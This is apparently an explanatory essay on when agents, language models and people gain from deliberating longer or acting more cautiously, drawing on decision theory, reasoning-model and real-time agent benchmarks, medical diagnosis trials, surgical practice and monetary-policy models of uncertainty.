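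The best threshold also depends on what else the agent could be doing. In *Time-varying decision boundaries*, Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017) consider a financial adviser who watches an asset go up or down and must say whether it is rising or falling. If clues are right 70% of the time and the wait between decisions is as long as 150 clues, the adviser should decide once one answer leads by 5 clues. If the wait drops to 50, the best lead is 3, because a mistake then causes a shorter delay before the next chance to earn.

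In all of these models, the agent must choose between two answers. A real agent can usually do something else, such as leave both volumes alone, and this changes what it should do when it decides quickly. If the logs are nearly worthless, the agent should soon stop reading them. It should then leave the data in place or look for a better source, because it has no reason to delete a volume based on a guess.

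An agent rarely knows exactly how strong its evidence is, so it will often set its threshold too high or too low. Bogacz and colleagues prove that a threshold somewhat too high lowers the earning rate less than one too low by the same amount. In the 70% row of the table, requiring a lead of 2 instead of 5 lowers the rate by about 9%, while requiring 8 lowers it by about 3%. This favours a slightly slow agent, as long as the evidence stays valid while the agent reads it.

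### Thresholds that change as time passes

A fixed threshold is best when the agent knows how strong its clues are. If it doesn't, the time it has already spent helps it judge their strength. Suppose half of an agent's problems come with clues that are right 70% of the time, and the other half come with clues that are pure noise. After 44 clues that split evenly, the probability that the problem is solvable has dropped from 50% to about 2%, so reading more would almost certainly be a waste.

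Malhotra and colleagues calculate the best policy for this mixture. The agent starts by requiring a lead of 4 and lowers the requirement over time, until at the 44th clue it should choose even if the evidence is tied. There is no deadline, and reading a clue uses only time. The required lead falls only because a long run of clues without a clear answer suggests that more clues won't produce one.

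The effect occurs only in some mixtures of problems. When the harder problems have clues that are right 60% of the time instead of 50%, the best lead stays at 5 for at least the first 50 clues. In a mixture of very easy problems (95%) and hard but solvable ones (60%), the best lead rises from 4 to 6, because a problem still undecided after several clues is probably a hard one that needs more clues. Even in this mixture, the agent should accept a lower probability of being right as time passes. An agent therefore needs a rule for giving up if some of its problems are hopeless, but can often keep a fixed threshold if all of them are solvable.

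Deadlines are another reason to lower the threshold. Frazier and Yu showed that it should fall faster when the deadline is likely to come sooner or is harder to predict. People don't clearly follow this rule. If they did, their accuracy would drop almost to chance just before a deadline, but it declined only slightly in an experiment by Karşılar and colleagues, which Standage, Wang and colleagues (2015) summarise in *Toward a unified view of the speed-accuracy trade-off*. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* casts doubt on a separate finding that people lower their thresholds on hard choices, because the model behind it fitted their choices poorly.

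### Two good options

The sequential test treats every decision as right or wrong. *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* (Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall, 2014) argues that in most natural decisions an animal instead gets the value of whatever it picks, so one that chooses the second-best piece of fruit still gets to eat it.

The two kinds of decision differ most when the options are equally good. The animal should then take either one at once, since the choice doesn't matter. A decision maker that follows the sequential test instead takes longest in this case, because it waits for random noise to carry the total to a threshold. With a required lead of 8, that takes 64 clues on average, compared with 37 when one option is better and 60% of clues point to it.

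An agent fetching a file from one of two identical servers could make the same mistake. So could the robot in the earlier example whose models disagree about which of two cups to pick up, if either cup will do.

Accuracy still matters when one kind of mistake is a disaster. Pirrone and colleagues give the example of an animal that hears a noise while feeding. If it takes too long to identify a predator, it dies, and if it runs from a harmless sound, it loses a meal. The animal should therefore need less evidence to run than if both mistakes were equally bad.

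An agent can also hold off when both options are poor. Pirrone and colleagues describe a model, based on how honeybees choose nest sites, that stays deadlocked between two equally bad options, leaving time for a better one to turn up. If the two options are equally good, it soon picks one at random. The standard drift diffusion model can't treat these two cases differently without extra information, because it tracks only the difference in value between the options.

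### A fast policy that waits for a slow planner

Some designers give an agent two decision systems, a fast one for routine steps and a slow one for hard ones. In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) built one such agent, PACT, to play FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without stepping into a hole. The fast part is a policy trained by reinforcement learning that picks each move from the current view. The slow part is a 2-billion-parameter language model that writes a plan for the whole route.

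The planner works in the background while the fast policy chooses the agent's moves. A simulation checks whether each plan avoids holes and reaches the goal, and the language model revises plans that fail. Before every move, PACT also measures the fast policy's uncertainty. It runs the policy's network several times with different units switched off at random and calculates how much the runs disagree, using the same entropy formula as for an ensemble. If the result exceeds 0.1, the agent stops and waits for the planner. If no plan arrives before a timeout, the fast policy takes over again. Once a plan passes the check, the agent follows it and ignores the fast policy, unless an unexpected slip forces it to replan.

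The table shows average reward, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Map | Fast policy alone | Language model alone | PACT | PACT moves that used the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 28% |
| 6 × 6, slippery | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 58% |
| 8 × 8 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 81% |

The combination beat both of its parts, by a wide margin on the two harder maps. But the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of pausing. PACT can switch to a finished plan even when the fast policy is confident, so some of the gain may not come from the uncertainty threshold. Checking the plans seems to matter a great deal. SayCan, an older method that uses the language model to choose one move at a time, called the model about as often as PACT did on the slippery map but scored only 0.53.

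The setting also favors slow planning. PACT had a hand-written simulator of the game, and its prompts listed which moves were safe. The grid doesn't change until the agent moves, so a pause lowers the score only if the agent has a time limit. The threshold of 0.1, just above the policy's average uncertainty of about 0.09, doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be, which is fine only because every hole is equally bad.

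### Longer reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a designer can make them write more or less of it. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested the effect of making a model keep thinking. Its accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average length of its reasoning increased from 385 to 1,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens.

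The sequential test can't produce a decline like this. Each of its clues is new and independent, so raising the threshold always lowers the error rate. A model that keeps reasoning, by contrast, mostly rereads the same question and its own earlier text. Another thousand tokens may add nothing, or may lead it to abandon a correct answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls the first outcome verbose overthinking and the second harmful overthinking. A rule that only saves tokens reduces verbose overthinking but may not prevent the errors caused by harmful overthinking.

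The point at which more reasoning starts to hurt depends on how hard the problem is. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked when models changed their answers and found that overthinking began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models tend to write too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones, and that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning. This alone doesn't show that length causes errors, since hard problems can produce both. The experiment that pushed a model to continue is better evidence, though a model made to continue may behave differently from one that continues without being pushed.

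Longer reasoning can make a model less accurate when the question contains distracting details. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports this effect in Claude models on simple questions with irrelevant material added. OpenAI's o3 stayed nearly perfect at every reasoning length, while o4-mini got worse when there were several distractors and it chose its own reasoning length. All of these models are now more than a year old.

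Recent models generally do better with more reasoning when nothing changes while they think. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 50 games and web tasks, and paused each task while the model was thinking. All six did better at a high reasoning setting than at a low one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 62% to 70%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 42% to 58%.

*Settle* (2026) trains a model to stop once its answer has become stable, though a stable answer can still be wrong. The first correct answer would be a poor stopping point because the model may still change it. In one example, the model first reached the correct answer after 1,235 tokens but later abandoned it.

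*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) adds a price for time. At each checkpoint t, a small network gives a probability p_t of stopping to act. The probability that the agent first stops at t is

q_t = p_t × (1 − p_0) × (1 − p_1) × … × (1 − p_{t−1}),

and training maximises the sum of q_t · γ^t · y_t over all the checkpoints. Here y_t records whether the action available at t agrees with a reference action, and γ is a number below 1 that shrinks the reward for each checkpoint the agent waits. Suppose acting now has an 80% chance of agreement and acting at the next checkpoint has a 90% chance. The agent should go on if 0.9γ is more than 0.8, which means if γ is above about 0.89. The network takes γ as an input, so a designer can ask the same agent to be more hasty or more patient.

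Agents also sometimes keep reasoning when they should be gathering information. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) scores agents on how strongly they favor their own reasoning over feedback from the environment. Warning signs include planning instead of acting (*analysis paralysis*), taking several actions without waiting for any of the results, and declaring a task finished without checking. All three come from trusting reasoning over observation, even though the last two look like haste.

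### When the world keeps moving

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, measured how much worse a model performs when its environment keeps changing while it thinks. They built 100 small video games that could run at normal speed, run slowly or freeze while a model thought. In one, the player types a code by clicking keys that keep moving. The table shows the share of games that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed.

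| Speed of the game | Low reasoning effort | Highest reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Frozen while the model thinks | 58% | 75% |

The extra reasoning added 17 points when the game paused while the model reasoned, and only 1 point at normal speed. The model could solve most of the games, but at normal speed they had changed by the time it acted.

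In Tang and colleagues' tests, more reasoning sometimes reduced success when time kept passing as the model reasoned. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 16% to 8%, a difference of only four tasks in 50. The researchers also ran a version in which simulated time advanced one second for every 64 tokens, so that server speed didn't affect the results. In that version, Claude Opus 5 fell from 44% at low effort to 30% at high effort, while Kimi-K3 rose from 24% to 36%. In a board game with a limit of ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit but kept rechecking its coordinates and took 12.5 seconds, so it ran out of time.

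With the clock running, 19% of failures came from not fitting deliberation to the available time. Three models with a fixed reasoning effort almost never failed this way, but speed alone did not prevent other timing mistakes. Acting when they should have waited, or waiting when they should have acted, caused 26% of their failures, compared with 9.5% for models at high effort.

An agent can avoid part of this conflict by thinking and acting at the same time. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) introduced AgileThinker, which runs quick reactions and extended planning together. AgileThinker did better than either method alone as games became harder and faster. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) uses a slow model's reasoning to improve a fast model's decisions, without making the fast model wait during play. PACT, by contrast, stops when it is unsure, which would be risky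 in a game where the player's snake keeps moving toward a wall.

Training agents under time limits also helps. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), agents trained this way did at least as well as a purely reactive agent, even under extreme time pressure. AgileThinker, whose models were trained without time limits, did much worse than the agents trained under time limits. This suggests that reasoning is still useful in a fast-changing environment if the agent has learned how much reasoning it has time for.

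Writing code gave GPT-6 Astra another way to do its slow thinking in advance. When Aggarwal and Welleck let it do this, it passed 31% of the games at normal speed instead of 9%. In the game with the moving keys, it wrote a script that found each key on the screen and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Such a script works only if the model can foresee what the script will have to recognise. Even with code, the model passed far fewer games than the 75% it passed when the games waited for it.

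## What happens when people slow down

Many medical researchers blame wrong diagnoses on hasty thinking, and they advise doctors to slow down. The advice draws on *dual-process theory*, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). If System 1 causes most errors, a doctor who takes longer should make fewer of them.

In most experiments, doctors who take longer over the same facts are about as accurate as doctors who hurry. A structured check of a first diagnosis helps a little, mainly on hard cases.

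### Telling doctors to be careful

Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, gave 20 written cases to residents (doctors in specialist training). They told 96 residents in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and 108 residents in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took about 30% longer per case and was no more accurate. But the groups came from different years, so the careful group may have been weaker to begin with, which could have hidden a benefit from slowing down.

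In *Disrupting Diagnostic Reasoning* (2015), Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues randomly assigned 152 residents and 46 experienced emergency physicians to fast or slow instructions. According to Monteiro's thesis, *The influence of task demands and experience on diagnostic accuracy* (2013), the fast group had to imagine a busy emergency department with a backlog of patients, and had about 30 minutes for 20 cases, with a timer running beside them. The slow group had 45 minutes and was told to consider all the data. The thesis also covers another experiment, with residents in their first three years of training.

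| Experiment | Doctors | Correct when told to be quick | Correct when told to be careful | Seconds per case, quick and careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Residents | 44.5% | 45.0% | 69 and 89 |
| Monteiro and colleagues | Residents | 43% | 43% | 55 and 73 (both groups of doctors) |
| Monteiro and colleagues | Emergency physicians | 70% | 71% | 55 and 73 (both groups of doctors) |
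| Monteiro, later experiment | Residents | 60% | 64% | 97 and 111 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, but a small benefit is still possible and could be worth having. The randomised experiment was designed to detect a difference of 4 percentage points, and the last row shows a difference of that size. The data can't distinguish Norman and colleagues' half-point difference from zero, but if it were real, it would mean one more correct diagnosis for every 67 minutes of extra work, which many hospitals would accept.

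The experiments also cover a narrow range of speeds. The "fast" doctors still spent about a minute on each case, and 97% of those in the randomised experiment finished all 20. Doctors with ten seconds per case would presumably do worse. After a minute, a doctor has probably read everything on the screen and will find no new clues by rereading it.

Monteiro and colleagues also interrupted doctors during half the cases. A simulated page gave the doctor a four-digit phone extension to remember, then a multiple-choice question replaced the case until the doctor answered it correctly. The interruptions added about 8 seconds per case and had no effect on accuracy. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (2022) describes three more attempts to find such an effect, including one that used anagrams as the interruption and one that added time pressure. These results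 may not extend to other work. Monteiro cites an observational study at two Australian hospitals in which nurses made more errors giving drugs when they were interrupted more often, though a hectic ward could cause both the interruptions and the errors.

Experience made far more difference than instructions did. The emergency physicians got 71% of cases right in an average of 54 seconds, while the residents got 43% right in 65 seconds.

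### Why wrong answers take longer

In both of Norman and colleagues' groups, residents took 17 seconds longer on average on the cases they got wrong than on the ones they got right. One possible reason is that fast doctors are better doctors.

A later experiment tested this by comparing each doctor's right answers with the same doctor's wrong ones. At three academic medical centres in the Netherlands and the United States, 117 internal medicine residents first judged six cases that came with a diagnosis, then diagnosed eight cases themselves. The researchers intended some of the first six to mislead the residents by bringing particular diseases to mind, but this had no significant effect, so the main analysis treated all errors alike. Residents again reached right answers faster than wrong ones (95% confidence interval for the difference, 4 to 24 seconds), which differences in skill between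 doctors can't explain.

Differences in difficulty between cases can make wrong answers slower than right ones, on average. Suppose a doctor reads clues until one diagnosis leads by three clues. In easy cases 80% of clues point to the right diagnosis, in hard cases 60% do, and the two kinds are equally common. This doctor reads an average of 6.3 clues before a right answer and 7.9 before a wrong one, because most wrong answers come from hard cases, which take longer. But stopping sooner, at a lead of two, would cut the doctor's accuracy from 88% to 82%.

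Difficulty remains a good explanation, though the researchers doubt it is the whole one because the residents were poor judges of their own performance. Differences in average confidence accounted for only 3% of the variation in accuracy between residents. Within each resident's own answers, however, confidence was about 12 points higher (out of 100) when the diagnosis was right, and the residents also rated those cases as less complex, so they evidently had some idea of which cases were hard.

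Wanting to look something up was not much use as a signal to slow down. The residents wanted to in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of the cases they got right, a gap that may be due to chance. A doctor who paused every time would also pause over most of the correct diagnoses.

### Checking a first answer against the evidence

*Deliberate reflection* gives the doctor specific work to do with the extra time. Mamede and Schmidt (2023), in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, illustrate it with a 48-year-old former smoker who has had three sudden attacks of breathlessness and chest tightness during exertion. The doctor goes through these steps:

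1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis, such as asthma.
2. List the findings that support it. The man wheezes, and his attacks follow exertion and then pass.
3. List the findings that speak against it. He is old for a first attack and has no history of allergy.
4. List what should be present if the diagnosis were right but isn't, such as prolonged breathing out.
5. Name an alternative, such as a blood clot in the lung, and repeat the steps for it.
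6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

The fourth step is the one a hurried reader is most likely to skip, since nothing on the page prompts it.

Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008), in *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, had 42 medical residents in Brazil each diagnose 16 cases, some by quick pattern recognition and others by reflection. Across all the cases combined, reflection made no significant difference to accuracy. It helped on complex cases but not on simple ones, though this contrast was only just statistically significant.

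In a follow-up that Mamede and Schmidt summarise, reflection improved residents' accuracy on complex cases by more than 35%. It made medical students more accurate on simple cases but less accurate on complex ones. Mamede and Schmidt suggest that reflection helps people retrieve and apply what they already know. For reflection to help, the problem has to be hard enough that the first answer may be wrong, and the person has to know enough to find a better one. In the mathematical models, longer deliberation was also most worthwhile on decisions of medium difficulty, but those models don't predict that extra thought will make anyone less accurate.

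Reflection can also correct errors with a known cause. In one experiment, residents read a Wikipedia page in the morning about either Q fever or Legionnaires' disease. That afternoon, they were more likely to misdiagnose patients who had a different illness that resembled the one they had read about. When they reviewed the cases using the structured procedure, their accuracy recovered to the level of residents who hadn't read the page.

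Other trials found no benefit. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) compared first impressions with a short and a long version of guided reflection in 186 students. Ilgen and colleagues had almost 400 clinicians list their three most likely diagnoses and then the findings for and against each, which didn't help either. Mamede and Schmidt object that listing the diagnoses first leaves clinicians little chance to think of a new one from the evidence. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

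It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the structure. Monteiro points out that reflection both imposes steps and takes more time, so comparing it with snap diagnosis can't separate the two effects. Mamede and Schmidt cite a study in which going through the case a second time helped as much as the full procedure. But in Monteiro's own experiment, an unstructured second look raised accuracy only from 60.5% to 61.5%. Telling doctors in advance to consider every relevant finding, or warning them about misleading details, hasn't helped and has sometimes made their diagnoses worse. Mamede and Schmidt conclude that checking helps only after a person has a tentative answer.

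Two meta-analyses, which pool results from many trials, found an average benefit between small and moderate. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) estimated that guided reflection improved participants' scores by 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) covered a wider set of reasoning tools in 29 studies with 2,732 participants. It found an effect of 0.20 (0.10 to 0.29) after excluding three studies that had trained people with the tool beforehand. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.20 would lift an average doctor to about the 58th percentile, and one of 0.38 to about the 65th.

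Staal and colleagues found no factor that predicted a larger benefit from reflection, which counts slightly against the view that difficulty determines whether it works. Mamede and Schmidt acknowledge that most of the research on deliberate reflection comes from their own programme, and that it has used only written cases containing everything the doctor needs.

### Surgeons who slow down at particular moments

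In *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) studied how expert surgeons move from routine to effortful work during an operation. They interviewed 28 surgeons for about an hour each and watched 5 liver, pancreas and bile duct surgeons perform 29 operations over 147 hours.

The most extreme form of slowing down was stopping the operation. In the mildest, which the researchers call *fine-tuning*, the surgeon kept operating while attending to some minor event. They say a surgeon was *drifting* if he or she failed to leave the automatic mode when the situation required it, which led to errors or near misses. Automatic work can therefore be attentive or inattentive, and someone timing the surgeon's hands might not be able to tell which.

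Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) sort the cues into two kinds in a companion paper, *‘Slowing Down When You Should’*. Surgeons plan some slow moments before the operation, either because a step is always delicate (tying the vessels at the top of the thyroid gland) or because a scan of the patient showed something abnormal. Others are responses to a surprise, such as a tumour that turns out to be stuck to the tissue around it. Surgeons said that fatigue and confidence affected whether they slowed down.

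The residents were poor at judging when they needed help, and the planned cues don't rely on that judgment. A surgeon who has decided in advance to slow down at the thyroid vessels doesn't need to feel doubt to do so. Similarly, the rule that an agent must always get confirmation before deleting a live volume applies even when the agent detects no problem. A surprise helps only if the surgeon notices it, and a tired or overconfident surgeon may not.

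Interviews and observation are good ways to discover that experts slow down, what prompts them to do it and what it looks like. They can't show how much harm slowing down prevents, because nobody compared similar operations with and without it. Surgeons may also remember helpful pauses more readily than unhelpful ones. The definition of drifting includes the bad result, so if a surgeon stays on autopilot through a risky step and nothing goes wrong, nobody is likely to record it as a failure to slow down. The observations also cover only five surgeons in one specialty.

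### After a mistake

People also slow down without being told to. In quick choice tasks, they tend to respond more slowly just after an error, and *How to measure post-error slowing* (2021) traces the prominence of this finding to the 1960s and 1970s. The traditional explanation is that people become more cautious after a mistake and want more evidence before responding again, which in the drift diffusion model means a higher threshold. If this is right, accuracy should rise after an error.

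People who slow down after an error are sometimes more accurate on their next attempt. In *Post-error slowing in sequential action* (2014), young adults typing short sequences of keys got 98% right after an error, compared with 96% after a correct sequence. In other studies, accuracy stays the same or falls. Some of the slowing may just be a reaction to surprise, since people slow down after the rare correct responses instead when a task is so hard that errors are frequent (*Examining post-error performance in a complex multitasking environment*, 2023).

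In *People are more error-prone after committing an error*, Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024) did not let people choose when to respond. Participants matched a symbol to one of four keys and had to press the key two seconds into each trial. The symbol appeared at a random moment before that, so the researchers controlled how long each person had to process it.

Participants were less accurate after an error even when they had more than a second to prepare. With no break between trials, they pressed the right key an estimated 96% of the time after a correct response and 91% after an error, once they had had enough time to work out which key it was. In a separate group with a two-second break between trials, the estimates were 97% and 95%. After an error, wrong presses were also more likely to repeat the key just pressed.

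Lapses of attention could produce runs of errors without one error causing the next. Adkins and colleagues consider this unlikely because mistimed presses didn't become more common around the errors, but they can't exclude it. Their experiment also can't show whether slowing down helps, because nobody was free to slow down. It suggests that someone who slows down after a mistake may only be making up for a brief impairment, and so may be no more accurate than before. *Post-error Slowing Reflects the Joint Impact of Adaptive and Maladaptive Processes* (2022) attributes the slowing to a mixture of useful caution and impaired processing, which would explain why the studies disagree.

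### What the extra time is for

Probably the best reason for a doctor to wait is to get new information, which the diagnosis experiments didn't allow. The doctors had only the information on the screen, so they couldn't order a blood test, repeat an examination or call a colleague. The 117 residents wanted to consult another resource in 63% of cases. The failure of the instruction to "be careful" is therefore no evidence against a delay that brings in new facts. Such a delay also has drawbacks, since doctors who reopen correct diagnoses may order needless tests and treat conditions that would never have done any harm.

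When no new facts are available, the trials favour checking a specific answer against specific evidence, provided the person knows the subject and the case is hard. The surgeons' practice of saving their attention for delicate steps could plausibly help, but nobody has measured its benefit. There is little reason to give people a general instruction to take more care.

Time spent preparing before a decision may help more than slowing down during it. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (2020), courses that teach doctors how to reason have had little or no effect on their diagnoses, while improving their knowledge of diseases looks more promising. Mamede and Schmidt describe an experiment in which residents reflected on a set of cases with the same complaint, such as jaundice, and paid special attention to how the diseases differed. A week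 later, the researchers tried to mislead them with a similar case, and the exercise protected the residents who had done it from the error.

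## Taking smaller steps and checking the result

An agent that takes a small action and checks the result gets new facts, unlike a doctor rereading a written case. But it still has to decide how small the action should be. In the 1960s, economists solved a simple version of this problem for governments that don't know how strongly their policies will affect the economy.

### Acting less when the effect is uncertain

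Suppose an agent has to warm a tank of water by T degrees. Each unit of heating raises the temperature by a degrees, but the agent isn't sure how strong the heater is. It has only an estimate of a, with mean m and standard deviation s. If it applies x units, and the harm from missing the target grows with the square of the miss, the expected harm is

E[(ax − T)²] = (mx − T)² + s²x².

The first part is the square of the average miss, which a full step of T/m would eliminate. The second part is the variance that the heating itself adds, and it grows with the step. The best compromise is where the derivative with respect to x, 2m(mx − T) + 2s²x, equals zero. This gives

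x = mT / (m² + s²).

Brainard (1967) introduced this analysis for economic policy in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*. The table applies the formula to a target of 10 degrees and a heater that adds 1 degree per unit on average.

| Standard deviation of a | Best step | Expected squared miss, best step | Expected squared miss, full step of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
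| 1 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | 400 |

With a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent aims 2 degrees short, because the variance added by the last 2 units of heating would do more harm than the extra warmth would do good. The best step is the full step divided by 1 + (s/m)², where s is the standard deviation and m is the mean. A little uncertainty therefore changes the step very little, and when the standard deviation is a quarter of the mean, the agent should act only 6% less. The economist Alan Blinder, a former central banker, advised policymakers to work out the right response while ignoring uncertainty, "and then do less". According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), he thought this advice extremely wise but admitted that the result behind it isn't robust.

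One reason is that it applies only to some kinds of uncertainty. The tank may also warm or cool for reasons unrelated to the heater, such as the weather. If this drift averages zero, has variance v and is independent of a, the expected squared miss becomes

(mx − T)² + s²x² + v.

The new term doesn't contain x, so the best step is the same however large v is. Economists call this *certainty equivalence*, and the Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999) credits the result to Henri Theil. An agent that combined both kinds of uncertainty into one score, and acted less when the score was high, would underheat the tank in unsettled weather.

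If the drift is correlated with the heater's strength, the best step can be larger than under certainty. With a covariance of k between the two, the formula becomes x = (mT − k)/(m² + s²). For a standard deviation of 0.5 and a covariance of −3, the best step is 10.4. In this case the tank tends to lose heat when the heater is strong, so a larger step partly cancels the drift. Brainard pointed out that such correlations could overturn his advice.

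Errors in measuring the present state usually don't change how large a step is best. The Bank of England article describes an exception, in which the policymaker can't tell which of two problems it faces. High demand raises both inflation and output, and the right response is to raise interest rates. A fall in supply raises inflation but lowers output, and the right response may be to cut them. If the output figures are unreliable, a mild change in rates hedges between the two responses.

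The formula also assumes that half an action has half the effect, which isn't true for a robot jumping a gap. And it treats overshooting as no worse than falling short. A carpenter who cuts too little off a board can cut it again, but one who cuts off too much needs a new board, so the carpenter should cut off less than the formula suggests.

x is the distance from the action the agent understands best. For the tank, that action is leaving the heater off. For a car on a motorway, it is probably driving on at a steady speed, so an unsure driver should make gentler changes to speed and direction rather than stop.

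### Repeating the step

An agent that can act again can keep reducing the shortfall. If the heater's strength varies unpredictably from one step to the next, the agent should reapply the formula to the remaining gap at each step. When the strength has a mean and standard deviation of 1, each step closes half the remaining gap on average, and the expected squared miss falls from 100 to 50, then 25, then 12.5. If the agent always tried to close the whole gap, the expected squared miss would stay at 100 because overshoots would offset the progress. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* derives a similar policy of moving part of the way each period as the best response to a shock.

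If the heater's strength is fixed, the first step also measures it. An agent with a perfect thermometer could apply a tiny amount of heat, calculate a exactly and finish the job in a second step. But if the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the agent would learn very little from a tiny step. If a follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a step of 1 unit removes only 20% of its variance, while a step of 5 units removes 86%. The agent therefore has a reason to take a larger step than it would from caution alone.

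### When uncertainty calls for stronger action

Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that a central bank may need to respond more strongly when it doesn't know how long inflation will persist. A simpler example shows why. Suppose an agent faces a problem of size 10, such as a fault spreading through a network. It can remove x of the problem today at a cost of x². By tomorrow, whatever remains will have grown or shrunk by a factor p, and the harm it does is the square of its size. The agent has to minimise

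x² + E[p²] · (10 − x)².

If p is certain to be 1, the agent should remove 5. If p still averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 1, E[p²] is 2 and the agent should remove 6.7. With a standard deviation of 2, it should remove 8.3.

An agent that is unsure whether a fault will spread should act more strongly than one that knows the fault will stay the same size, provided it knows what its own fix will do. The uncertain number multiplies whatever the agent leaves unfixed, so fixing more of the fault reduces the risk. In the tank example, doing less reduces the risk because the uncertain number multiplies the agent's own action.

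The effect disappears in the example if acting carries no penalty, because the agent should then remove the whole problem whatever the value of p. Söderström's model behaves similarly. Pinkwart (2010), in *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation*, explains that the stronger response appears only if the central bank cares about stabilizing output as well as inflation. For a bank that cares only about inflation, Söderström found that the uncertainty makes no difference, although Craine had found in 1979 that it calls for stronger action. Pinkwart traces the disagreement to an assumption about whether persistence and new inflation shocks are correlated.

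Caution can also backfire because of other people's expectations. In 2019 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, defended a cautious decision by saying that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2023), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, argue that such caution can leave a central bank worse off, because firms and households act on what they expect it to do.

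Suppose a shock is about to lower inflation by 1 percentage point. A 1-point cut in interest rates raises inflation by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so Brainard's formula gives a cut of 0.8. If nobody foresaw the shock, inflation ends up 0.2 points below target on average, which the bank accepts in exchange for a less uncertain result. But if the public foresees both the shock and the cautious response, it expects inflation to be 0.2 points below target, and in the model that expectation lowers inflation by another 0.2. The bank now faces a shortfall of 1.2 and cuts by 0.96, which the public also foresees. This continues until the bank cuts by a full point and inflation is 0.25 points below target. A bank that had ignored its uncertainty would have made the same cut and, on average, hit the target.

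Dupraz and colleagues conclude that society would do better to appoint central bankers who worry less about uncertainty than the public does, though they still recommend caution toward unforeseen shocks. The problem arises only when others adjust to the caution in a way that makes the task bigger. A water tank doesn't do this, but an AI agent's users might. If they learned that a coding agent makes only half of each change they ask for, they could start asking for twice as much.

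Planning for the worst case doesn't settle the question either. Dupraz and colleagues say that economists who use this approach usually find that uncertainty calls for stronger action, but Gadi Barlevy has given examples in which it calls for weaker action.

### Letting results set the step size

Brainard's formula requires the agent to know how uncertain it is, which agents often judge badly. A *trust-region algorithm* adjusts the step from experience instead. Mathematicians use such algorithms to find the lowest point of a complicated function. The textbook chapter *Trust-Region Methods* gives a standard version:

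1. Build a simple model of the function around the current point.
2. Find the step that improves the model's value most, without going further than a limit called the radius.
3. Try the step and divide the actual improvement by the predicted improvement.
4. If this ratio is below 1/4, cut the radius to a quarter of its size. If it is above 3/4 and the step reached the limit, double the radius, up to a fixed maximum. Otherwise leave the radius alone.
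5. Keep the new point if the ratio is above a small threshold, such as 0.1. Otherwise go back to the old point.

Suppose an agent adjusts a dial to reduce a machine's energy use. At setting x, the machine actually uses 20 − 8x + x² + x³ units per hour. The agent starts at 0, where its model is 20 − 8x + x², which leaves out the cubic term. The model predicts the lowest use at a setting of 4, just within the starting radius.

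| Starting point | Radius | Step | Predicted saving | Actual saving | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | −48 | −3 | Go back, cut radius to 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | Keep, double radius to 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.91 | Keep, leave radius at 2 |

The first step raises energy use from 20 to 68, so the agent returns to 0 and tries a step of 1, which works almost as well as predicted. It then builds a new model at its new position. The third step stops well inside the radius, so its success is not evidence that a larger radius would be safe. After these three steps, the dial is at 1.375, close to the true best setting of 1.33.

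Going back is easy when a step is only a calculation on a computer. In the world, the machine would use 68 units an hour until the agent noticed, and an agent that had deleted a volume couldn't go back at all. An agent acting in the world should therefore start with a small radius. This needn't slow it down for long, because five good predictions in a row can raise a radius of 0.1 to 3.2. The radius also shrinks faster than it grows, since one bad prediction undoes two doublings.

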